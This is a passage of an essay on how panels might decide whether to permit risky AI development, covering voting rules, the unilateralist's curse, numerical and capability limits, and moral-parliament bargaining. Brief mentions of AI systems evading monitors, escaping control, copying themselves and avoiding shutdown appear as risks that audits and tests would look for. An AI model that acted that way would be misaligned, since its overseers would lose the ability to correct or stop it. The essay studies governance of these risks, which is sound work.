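Each of these rules is a median with phantom values at 0% or 100%, so members gain nothing by voting against their own estimate. But unanimity gives the most pessimistic member a veto, and larger panels make a veto more likely. If one person in twenty would refuse, a randomly chosen panel of a hundred would agree unanimously to proceed less than 1% of the time.

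Majority voting can give a different result from the median rule when members have different limits. Suppose three members estimate the risk at 1%, 2% and 4%, and their limits are 0.5%, 5% and 3.2% respectively. The first and third vote to refuse, so the development is rejected by two votes to one. But the median estimate is 2% and the median limit is 3.2%, so a panel that settled the two questions separately would proceed. The choice of procedure can therefore decide the outcome, and the panel should make that choice in advance.

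### When any one developer may go ahead

When several developers can build the same dangerous system and none needs the others' permission, a single vote is in effect enough to authorize it, a rule hardly any panel would accept. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that projects under this rule go ahead more often than they should, even if every actor cares only about the common good. In their model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is its true value plus a random error, and an actor who gets a positive estimate goes ahead. A harmful project therefore goes ahead if just one actor overestimates its value badly enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

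The table below applies the idea to five judges who independently vote on whether a system is safe. Each has a 30% chance of being wrong, whether the system is safe or dangerous. The last column assumes that one system in ten is dangerous, the benefit is 1 and the loss is 30.

| Votes needed to proceed | Dangerous system goes ahead | Safe system stopped | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 0.2% | −1.60 |
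| Three | 16% | 16% | +0.26 |
| Four | 3% | 47% | +0.38 |
| Five | 0.2% | 83% | +0.14 |

The risk that someone goes ahead with a dangerous system grows with the number of developers. If twenty developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%. With five developers, keeping that chance to 5% requires each to be wrong only about 1% of the time. A developer with rivals should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety than one without. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage unilateral action.

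*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends individual initiative and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The table partly supports this defense, because the one-vote rule almost never stops a safe project. That makes it a good rule for projects that do little damage when they fail, but a bad one when a failure does 30 times as much harm as a success does good.

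### When should permission need more than a majority?

In the table, requiring four votes gives the best result because permitting a dangerous system causes a much greater loss than stopping a safe one. But the judges in the table voted only on whether the system was safe. Members of the example panel had already allowed for the size of the loss when they compared their estimates with the 3.2% limit. Requiring four votes from them for the same reason would count the loss twice, so unequal losses justify either a low limit or a supermajority, but not automatically both.

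Irreversible loss is a separate reason for caution. The break-even formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead, but a panel that refuses can change its mind later. Suppose a test will soon reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. The member at 2% values going ahead now at 0.98 − 0.02 × 30, or 0.38 of the benefit. This member would vote yes in an immediate vote, but waiting for the result is better unless the delay uses up more than 61% of the benefit. For the member at 0.1%, waiting is better only if it uses up less than 3%. Real tests are much less conclusive, so waiting for them is worth less.

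Requiring a supermajority gives little protection against a mistake that all members share. It also looks attractive when members use the same sources, since three votes then represent less independent evidence than they appear to. Suppose a faulty safety test has a 10% chance of convincing all five judges that a dangerous system is safe. A dangerous system then goes ahead 25% of the time under majority rule, 13% when four votes are required and 10% under unanimity. The expected values fall to +0.01, +0.09 and −0.16. Unanimity is then worse than refusing everything, because it stops most safe systems and still approves a dangerous one whenever the test misleads all five judges. A second, independently designed test would help more than a stricter voting rule.

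### What refusal costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has a commercial interest in such forecasts, but still calls for slower progress.

Suppose a development would save 10 million lives a year. Delaying it by a year would lose those 10 million lives, which equals the expected loss from a 1.25% chance of 800 million deaths. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. The members at 0.1% and 0.5% think the entire risk is smaller than that, so they would never accept the delay. The member at 2% would accept it only if it removed almost two-thirds of the risk. For the member at 10%,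 removing an eighth of the risk would be enough, and for the member at 40%, about 3% of it. The choice depends on how much people would achieve with the extra time, which might be nothing if a less careful developer simply caught up.

Refusal leaves other dangers in place too. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also calculated what share of all catastrophic risk each expert attributed to AI. The median was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly separate the other risks from it. These figures don't measure how much AI would reduce the other risks, but they do mean that some catastrophic risk would remain even if AI progressed slowly. Requiring four votes to permit protects people AI would harm but fails those it would have saved. Requiring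 four votes to forbid favors the people AI would save over those it would harm, and under that rule the example panel would go ahead.

A yes-or-no vote can also hide a better option. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build and test their systems, so it is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. The panel can account for this in the formula by treating each version of a project as a separate proposal. Suppose added safeguards would cut every member's estimate by 80% and reduce the benefit by a fifth. The limit would fall to 2.6%, but the linear pool would fall to 2.1%, and four of the five members would now vote to proceed. The project would pass under every rule above except unanimity.

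### Numerical limits from nuclear and aviation safety

Some industries already have numerical limits. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both as possible models for AI. Regulators set these limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) contrasts this with AI, where it found no developer, let alone a regulator, that had explicitly set one.

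A rough calculation shows that the nuclear limits would be strict if applied to AI. The median LEAP expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. This implies that an average person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 0.2% over about 24 years, or one in 12,000 a year. That is slightly below the "unacceptable" line and about 80 times the "broadly acceptable" level. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If that catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would be about one in 64,000 a year, still about 16 times the "broadly acceptable" level.

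The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The nuclear figures apply to one plant, while the forecasts cover a whole technology. A limit on each person's risk also does not distinguish between people dying separately and dying all at once, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone concerned about human extinction in particular.

Koessler and colleagues argue that numerical limits on risk could stop companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after they have seen the results. But they warn that these limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability limits, the levels of performance that trigger extra safety measures. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk limits are mostly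 based on weighing total harms against benefits, but regulators can consult the public and set stricter limits for vulnerable groups. Some other ways of judging risk depend on whether the people affected have consented.

In practice, AI companies have mostly set their own limits and defined them by capability, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later scored companies on how well they defined their risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined the severity of a harm with its probability. xAI came closest to a numerical tolerance, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion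 in damage from misuse, but it set no tolerance for loss of control.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. If each developer compares its model with those already on the market, small increases can add up. Seven releases that each add half a percentage point would together exceed a 3.2% limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a level of risk that society has accepted, developers' thresholds give only a "veneer of safety". That is harsh on companies that do hold back models, but the developer usually both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

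### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

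The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge whether development would be safe and the public to judge whether it wants the result. Refusal is the default, and either group can keep it in place. But the statement doesn't specify how large the consensus must be, who counts as a scientist in the relevant field, or who declares that the conditions have been met.

The decision could depend on how large a share of experts must agree. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. If lifting the ban required more than three-quarters of experts to consider the risk acceptable, either the limit on acceptable risk would have to be at least 12% or the estimates would have to fall. The estimates might well fall if developers could demonstrate reliable safeguards, since the forecasts were not about any particular system.

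Public support is easier to measure, though the result depends on the question asked. In a poll quoted in the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. These figures show support for the ban, but not what level of approval would be enough to end it, or in which countries.

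### Limits on capability

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that AI developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The main measure would be perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not say what the first limit should be.

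A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman did write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and a citizens' assembly is one way to put that question to the public.

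With a limit on capability, developers can check a number they can measure instead of arguing about a probability they can't observe. But people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about where to set the limit. Suppose the example panel's estimates apply to the next system, and everyone agrees that the risk doubles with each further step in capability. If the maximum acceptable risk is 3.2%, the member who estimates 0.1% would set the capability limit five steps beyond the next system, and the member who estimates 2% would set it less than one step beyond. The members who estimate 10% and 40% would say that the next system is already over the limit.

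There may be little time to settle this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in under eight months, compared with about four and a half years at the earlier rate. They also note that OpenAI measures the score on text from its own codebase, so it supplies the test for a limit it has to obey.

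Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which lowers their perplexity and makes them look closer to any shared limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. A commenter raised the harder problem that a developer could probably worsen its score on purpose with almost no loss of useful ability.

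Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own scores, but objects that the yardstick covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection.

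| OpenAI model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It might also push companies toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Kaplan would instead track capability after all training, whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are harder to game than one number, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when they disagree.

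Neither company's proposal settles who should set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. A limit that kept every company in its current position would favor the leader. In his second essay, Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory audits and speed limits, which would move the decision to elected lawmakers. He also calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

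Kaplan suggests having outside auditors work inside the companies to judge compliance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already tried something similar. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers advance faster. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the public has to take the auditor's conclusions on trust.

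## Could rival worldviews bargain instead of agreeing on a number?

People who can't agree on the size of a risk, or on how much of it to allow, can still look for an action they would all accept. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 40% might both accept a year of testing if each gets something else in return. The parties to this bargain are worldviews, meaning sets of values and beliefs, and none has to adopt another's estimate.

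### The moral parliament

Philosophers first developed this idea for a single person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Suppose someone gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. The egoists would win on most issues, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on other issues in exchange for something they care about greatly. Bostrom suggests that this person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

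*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies the parliament's rules. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise. They then use proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The example panel shows how this helps a minority. With the three-point benefit, three of its five members would permit the development and two would refuse it, so a parliament of 100 delegates would have 60 who would permit it and 40 who would refuse. The table gives invented values for three options.

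| | Launch now | Launch with strict conditions | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting faction (60 seats) | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Refusing faction (40 seats) | 0 | 70 | 100 |

Under majority rule, the permitting faction launches and has no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting without a deal, there is a 60% chance of a launch and a 40% chance of none. The permitting faction can then expect 60 points and the refusing faction 40, so both prefer strict conditions, which give each of them 70 for certain. The majority makes a concession because it can't be sure of winning. With more than 70 seats, it would prefer the uncertain vote to this compromise. A minority with 10 seats could still win a concession, but only one that left the majority with more than 90 points.

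Bostrom and Ord didn't want a person's moral choices to depend on an actual lottery, so the delegates bargain while mistakenly believing that a lottery will decide. The parliament then adopts whichever option received the most votes, and the delegates never find out.

### When the delegates are real factions

The fake lottery only works on imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time, and a majority that knows the lottery is fake has no reason to compromise. A panel that wants to give minorities this kind of bargaining power has to hold a real lottery and accept the result.

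A real lottery is dangerous when the panel can reconsider a refusal every year but can't undo a launch. If only a faction with 10% of the seats wants a launch, it has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten yearly draws. Factions can also prefer the lottery to a mediocre compromise. If the two factions had equal numbers of seats and strict conditions were worth only 45 to each, both would rather toss a coin.

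Real factions can also misrepresent what they want. The permitting faction could claim that strict conditions are worth only 50 to it, less than the 60 it expects from the lottery, and hold out for weaker ones. This is less of a problem for one person weighing theories alone. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organization Rethink Priorities, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's point that theories can't hide their preferences, so a person who misstates one is only deceiving themselves. Rethink Priorities also asks whether delegates should be allowed to extort one another and, if not, how to forbid it. A person imagining the delegates can assume they never make threats, but a real panel needs rules and someone to enforce them.

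### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

Threats work because a bargain depends on what each party gets if bargaining fails, which economists call the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard formula for predicting a bargain in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a weighted version to moral theories. If theory i has weight pᵢ, values an option at uᵢ and would get dᵢ without an agreement, the parties choose the option that maximizes

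(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Each bracket is one party's gain over the disagreement point. If an option gives any party no gain, the product is zero, so any option from which everyone gains something scores higher.

Suppose two sides with weights of 60% and 40% must divide $100 million, and each cares only about how much it receives. If x is the stronger side's fraction and neither side gets anything without a deal, they maximize

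x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

This is highest where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6, a split of 60 to 40. Now suppose the stronger side keeps half the money even if talks fail. Its gain from a deal is then x − 0.5, and the condition becomes 0.6/(x − 0.5) = 0.4/(1 − x), so x = 0.8. The stronger side gets $80 million and the weaker side $20 million. In this simple case, the formula gives each side what it could keep without a deal and divides the rest 60 to 40.

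| If talks fail | Side with 60% weight | Side with 40% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | $60 million | $40 million |
| The 60% side keeps $50 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| The 40% side keeps $50 million | $30 million | $70 million |

The power to act alone can therefore matter more than the weights. In the last row, the side with less weight gets more than twice as much money as the other. In negotiations about AI, a company that can train a system without anyone's permission has this kind of power, and so does a government that can shut down its data centers.

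The legal default matters for the same reason. In the launch example, if the developer may go ahead when talks fail, the permitting faction already has its best outcome and can't gain from any deal. If the law forbids a launch without an agreement, the same is true of the refusing faction. Strict conditions are likely only if both sides have something to lose if talks fail. If failure would give each side its worst outcome, the formula selects strict conditions whenever both sides have between 30% and 70% of the weight.

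When one person treats moral uncertainty as a bargain between theories, no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery to pick which theory to follow, and doing nothing. They would choose whichever leads to sensible advice. A panel of real factions can't choose so freely, because law and power largely determine what happens when its talks fail.

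A disagreement point that is bad enough for the large faction can even let a tiny faction win outright. Suppose two factions with 99% and 1% of the weight disagree about a rule. Each values its own version at 1 and the other's at 0. If talks fail, the large faction gets −200 and the small one gets 0. The formula then selects the small faction's version in full. The small faction could be a group that holds a copy of a dangerous model and would publish it if the others refused its demands.

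The formula also treats a compromise and a gamble as equally good if they give each side the same expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a flaw. They doubt that people who want to split a donation between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. For AI, the formula could rate a 60% chance of an unrestricted launch as highly as a compromise that all sides would find easier to accept.

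### Giving each side its share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a simpler disagreement point for divisible resources, which they call the "moral marketplace". Each worldview owns a share that matches its probability and, if there is no deal, spends that share as it likes. A donor who assigns 60% probability to a theory that favors deworming pills and 40% to one that favors soup kitchens would divide the money 60 to 40. The worldviews depart from this split only when a deal would leave each better off.

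Such deals are most useful when the two sides would otherwise work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is unsure whether creating more people is good or bad. If half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Under either view, spending everything on bed nets against malaria would be better than this split, although it isn't the best option under either.

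Their numbers also fit two sides that plan to fund opposing campaigns, one to speed up AI and one to slow it down. Spending the whole combined budget on one campaign would be worth +10 to its supporters and −10 to its opponents, while spending it all on pandemic protection would be worth +3 to both. If each side controls half the budget, the campaigns together are worth zero to each side, so both gain by funding pandemic protection instead. If the split is 60% to 40%, the campaigns are worth +2 to the side with 60% and −2 to the other, and both still prefer pandemic protection.

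If the stronger side had more than 65% of the money, it would refuse to give up its whole campaign, but a partial deal would still help both sides. With shares of 70% and 30%, each side could move 30% of the combined budget to pandemic protection, since those parts of the two campaigns would only have canceled out. The stronger side would keep the remaining 40% for its campaign.

When the two sides' projects don't interfere with each other, deals are harder to find. Rethink Priorities estimates that two equal sides will pool their money only if each thinks the shared project is at least half as good as its own favorite. The guide suggests that people who focus on the present and people who focus on the distant future might both value pandemic prevention.

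Some large donors already divide money among worldviews. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, calls this worldview diversification. It doesn't think people can compare all moral views on one scale, so it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each view. It accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". In 2026 it was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity and had committed $1 billion to global health programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

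Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explains how this approach keeps one view from taking the whole budget just because it claims higher stakes. Suppose a donor is 60% confident in a view that prioritizes preventing human extinction and 40% confident in one that prioritizes helping people in poverty now. If preventing extinction is hundreds of times more valuable on the first view, maximizing the average value across the two views sends it all the money, and might do so even if the donor were only 1% confident in it. Under proportional splitting, a view held with 1% confidence controls 1% of the budget. Diversifying can also make sense without moral uncertainty, because if the best projects in each area are limited, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere.

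### What can the sides divide in an AI dispute?

A donor can easily split money between soup kitchens and deworming pills because funding one doesn't make the other less effective. The things at stake in an AI dispute are often more closely connected. The table shows possible bargains between a side with 60% of the weight that wants fast development and a side with 40% that wants caution.

| What they divide | Possible bargain | How it could fail |
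|---|---|---|
| Research money | 60% for more capable systems, 40% for safety | The research on capability creates the danger that the cautious side fears |
| Computing power | 40% reserved for safety tests | The other 60% is enough to build the dangerous system |
| Time | Release in four years, when one side wants it now and the other in ten years | Nobody uses the time to reduce the risk |
| Conditions on release | Access only for vetted users | Someone steals a copy, or the system escapes control before release |
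| A single irreversible launch | A 60% chance of a launch | The losing side gets nothing |

The choice in the last row can't be divided, because nobody can carry out 60% of a launch. Even when a choice can be divided, doing so mechanically can be the worst option, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show with an invented mining disaster. Ten giraffes are in one flooding shaft and 20 canaries are in another, and a rescuer has only enough bricks to block one shaft. One moral view counts every animal equally and would save the canaries. The other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe and would save the giraffes. If the rescuer gives each view half the bricks, debris washes into both shafts and all the animals die.

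Kaczmarek and colleagues give each view a lottery ticket instead of bricks. The winning view decides for everyone, but the views can make a deal before the draw. If the rescuer blocks neither shaft, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. A fair draw has an expected value of 15 for the view that counts every animal equally and 7.5 for the other. Leaving both shafts open gives them 16 and 8, so both accept this option, although neither would have chosen it alone.

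When no such option exists, the outcome depends on the lottery. In another of their cases, a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version in which the person takes the option most likely to win the lottery. For an AI launch, this version would avoid leaving the decision to chance, but the faction with less support would have no influence if there was no deal.

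A panel can find more deals by settling several questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two separate moral choices, and the next table applies their numbers to AI. The optimistic side cares mostly about using a public computing budget for medicine, and the cautious side cares mostly about testing a new system for a year. Each cell lists the optimistic side's value first.

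| | Computing for medicine | Computing for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 and −10 | −9 and −9 |
| Release after a year of tests | 9 and 9 | −10 and 10 |

If two equally weighted sides settle the questions separately, the formula gives a coin toss for each question, and each side's expected value is zero. If they settle both questions together, they choose medicine and a year of tests, which is worth 9 to each side.

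Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see another problem with bargaining, because its advice can depend on how someone groups the decisions. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was a worse guide than maximizing expected value across moral theories. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together all the plans they can decide on now. A panel could apply this to everything within its authority, but the result would still depend on who defines that authority.

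Larger packages can't solve every dispute, because a research budget granted after a launch is worth little to someone who thinks the launch may kill everyone. The cautious side has to receive its part of the deal before the launch and believe that this will make the launch safer.

Separate votes can also produce a cycle, as Newberry and Ord point out. Suppose one-third of the delegates rank a launch first, a delay second and a ban third, and another third rank a delay first, a ban second and a launch third. The rest rank a ban first but prefer a launch to a delay, because a delay would let careless rivals take the lead. Two-thirds then prefer a launch to a delay, two-thirds a delay to a ban, and two-thirds a ban to a launch, so the result depends on which options the panel compares last.

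### The same delegates, different results

Rethink Priorities has built an online Moral Parliament Tool that lets people compare these rules. Users choose worldviews, give them delegates and select from 19 hypothetical charity projects. Each worldview has scores for how much it values different kinds of beings, present or future people, justice, preventing harm and other goods, and avoiding risk. Each project has scores for whom it helps, how much good it would do and how likely it is to fail. The tool uses these scores to calculate how highly each worldview rates each project, and the user then picks a rule for combining the ratings.

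Rethink Priorities tested the tool with a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. About two-thirds of its members were utilitarians of some kind. The delegates had to divide money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | How it divided the money |
|---|---|
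| Follow the worldview with the most delegates | Mainly to preventing catastrophes |
| Maximize expected value across worldviews | To shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | To shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Across several causes |
| Moral marketplace or Nash bargaining | Across the most causes |

Factual assumptions mattered at least as much as moral ones. One project aimed to win support for safety laws by making the public aware of existential threats. It did poorly under most rules at first. When the researchers increased its assumed benefits tenfold, it did well under expected value and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

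In a hypothetical AI panel of ten delegates, the choice of decision rule could determine whether a launch goes ahead. Four delegates represent builders, three represent regulators and three want to wait.

| Delegates | Launch now | Launch with audits | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 builders | 100 | 80 | 25 |
| 3 regulators | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 who want to wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |

If the largest group decides, the panel launches now. Under approval voting, delegates can support more than one option. If they approve every option worth at least 80% of their favorite, a launch with audits wins with seven votes. Nash bargaining also selects audits, assuming that failing to agree is worth zero to everyone and the panel can't use lotteries. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, which is waiting. Its lowest score is 25, compared with 20 for a launch with audits and 0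 for launching now.

Like the worst-case rule for estimates, maximin lets one extreme delegate change the result. Suppose an eleventh delegate joins who values launching now at 100, launching with audits at 10 and waiting at 0. The lowest scores become 0 for launching now, 10 for launching with audits and 0 for waiting, so maximin switches from waiting to launching with audits. Approval voting still selects launching with audits, by seven votes to five.

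Rethink Priorities concludes that uncertainty about worldviews leads to uncertainty about which rule to use. Newberry and Ord face a similar problem, because political theorists don't agree on how a parliament should work. A panel that switches from pooling formulas to bargaining therefore still faces a dispute about which bargaining rule to use.

### Who gets a seat, and how much weight?

A person using a moral parliament can set the weights according to how much they believe each theory, but a panel has no single set of beliefs to consult. If each member of the example panel gets an equal number of seats, the permitting side has 60% of them. If seats follow public opinion, the cautious side would have a majority, based on the earlier poll on superhuman AI. Rethink Priorities lets users match the delegates to a target population or to the weight they think each group deserves. This makes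 the judgment visible, but somebody still has to make it and defend it to the people who get less weight.

Organizers also have to decide what counts as one worldview. Suppose the permitting side consists of people who trust competition and people who trust the AI companies, each with 30% of the weight. If these count as two worldviews, the refusing side now wins with 40% under a rule that follows the largest single worldview. Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by letting delegates vote as individuals. The weighted Nash formula also avoids it, since dividing a worldview into two identical ones doesn't change the result (x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6).

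Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted version of Nash's formula, because each side's share already determines what it gets if talks fail. A real faction could exploit this by registering as two parties. If two factions would otherwise divide the gains from a deal equally, the one that registers twice has its gain counted twice in the product and receives two-thirds of the gains. A panel that uses bargaining therefore needs the weighted formula or strict rules about who may form a new faction.

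Under a rule that maximizes expected value, a worldview with 1% of the weight decides every question that affects humanity's distant future if it values that future a million times more than the others value anything. Nash bargaining prevents this by picking the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what happens if they reach no deal. Multiplying all of one party's values by a million multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the best option stays the same. But a party with extreme values can still win if only the others fear the disagreement point.

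### Should people bargain over facts?

Letting a small chance of an enormous loss dominate a decision isn't obviously a mistake. Plant compares two alternatives to saving one life for certain. One is a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The other is converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which saving a soul is worth a billion lives. Plant thinks it can be reasonable to take the gamble but a mistake to choose the conversion, because saving a billion lives would certainly be valuable, whereas the value of the conversion is itself in doubt.

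AI catastrophe is much closer to the gamble, because almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible and the main dispute is whether it will happen. Giving the possibility its own small party would be a mistake. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as success would be good should refuse to go ahead, since their break-even limit is about 1%. But in a parliament with 98 delegates who are sure that AI is safe and two who are sure it is deadly, the two could win only small concessions. Each delegate should instead consider all the possible outcomes.

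Rethink Priorities' tool mostly works this way. Its worldviews differ in values and attitudes to risk, but they share one set of assumptions about what each project would achieve. The organization has also used the tool for a parliament on how to build the effective altruism movement, with worldviews based on different beliefs about strategy. An AI parliament would probably have to combine the two approaches, since people who disagree about the risk often disagree about values too.

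Bargaining also gives people a poor reason to believe something. If one engineer thinks a bridge can carry 10 tons and another thinks 40, they should test the bridge, not settle on 25 because they have equal bargaining power. A panel should likewise share evidence and pool its members' estimates where it can, and bargain mainly over values, money and conditions. But years of argument have barely narrowed the gap on AI catastrophe. Bargaining then lets the sides agree on an action without pretending to agree on the risk.

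Rethink Priorities suggests that people with different forecasts of AI progress could make a deal by betting against each other. Suppose the cautious side thinks rapid progress by 2030 is 80% likely and the optimistic side thinks it is 20% likely. The optimistic side could give $50 million to safety research now, in return for $100 million in 2031 if rapid progress hasn't happened. The cautious side expects to repay $20 million on average, and the optimistic side expects to receive $80 million. Both expect to gain $30 million, but only because they hold incompatible beliefs, so this is another case of spurious unanimity. The winner may also be unable to collect because, as Rethink Priorities warns, circumstances can change before the payment is due.

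Another kind of wager works even if both sides hold the same beliefs. Safety research may do the most good if AI advances quickly, and poverty relief may do the most good if it doesn't. Two sides that both put the chance of rapid progress at 50% could agree to move $50 million from poverty relief to safety research if progress is rapid, and from safety research to poverty relief if it isn't. Each side would give up money when it would achieve less with it and gain money when it would achieve more. Both sides would have to know whether progress is rapid while there is still time to spend the money.

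Bargaining can also discourage research if each side's share depends on how plausible its view seems. Plant imagines a philanthropist who is split 60 to 40 between two views and expects further study to make the split even. The delegates for the favored view would lose part of their budget, so they have a reason to oppose the study. An AI company or campaign group could similarly resist a safety test that might reduce its influence.

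Real factions may be more willing to accept tests because they often expect to be proved right, as both sides did in the adversarial collaboration. A panel could ask them to agree in advance on how test results will change the conditions for a launch. For example, the agreement could require another year of testing if independent evaluators find that a system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and relax the conditions if several well-designed tests find no such ability. The sides would still have to bargain over how much each result should count, but before knowing which side the results will help.

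## What can panels of ordinary citizens decide about AI risk?

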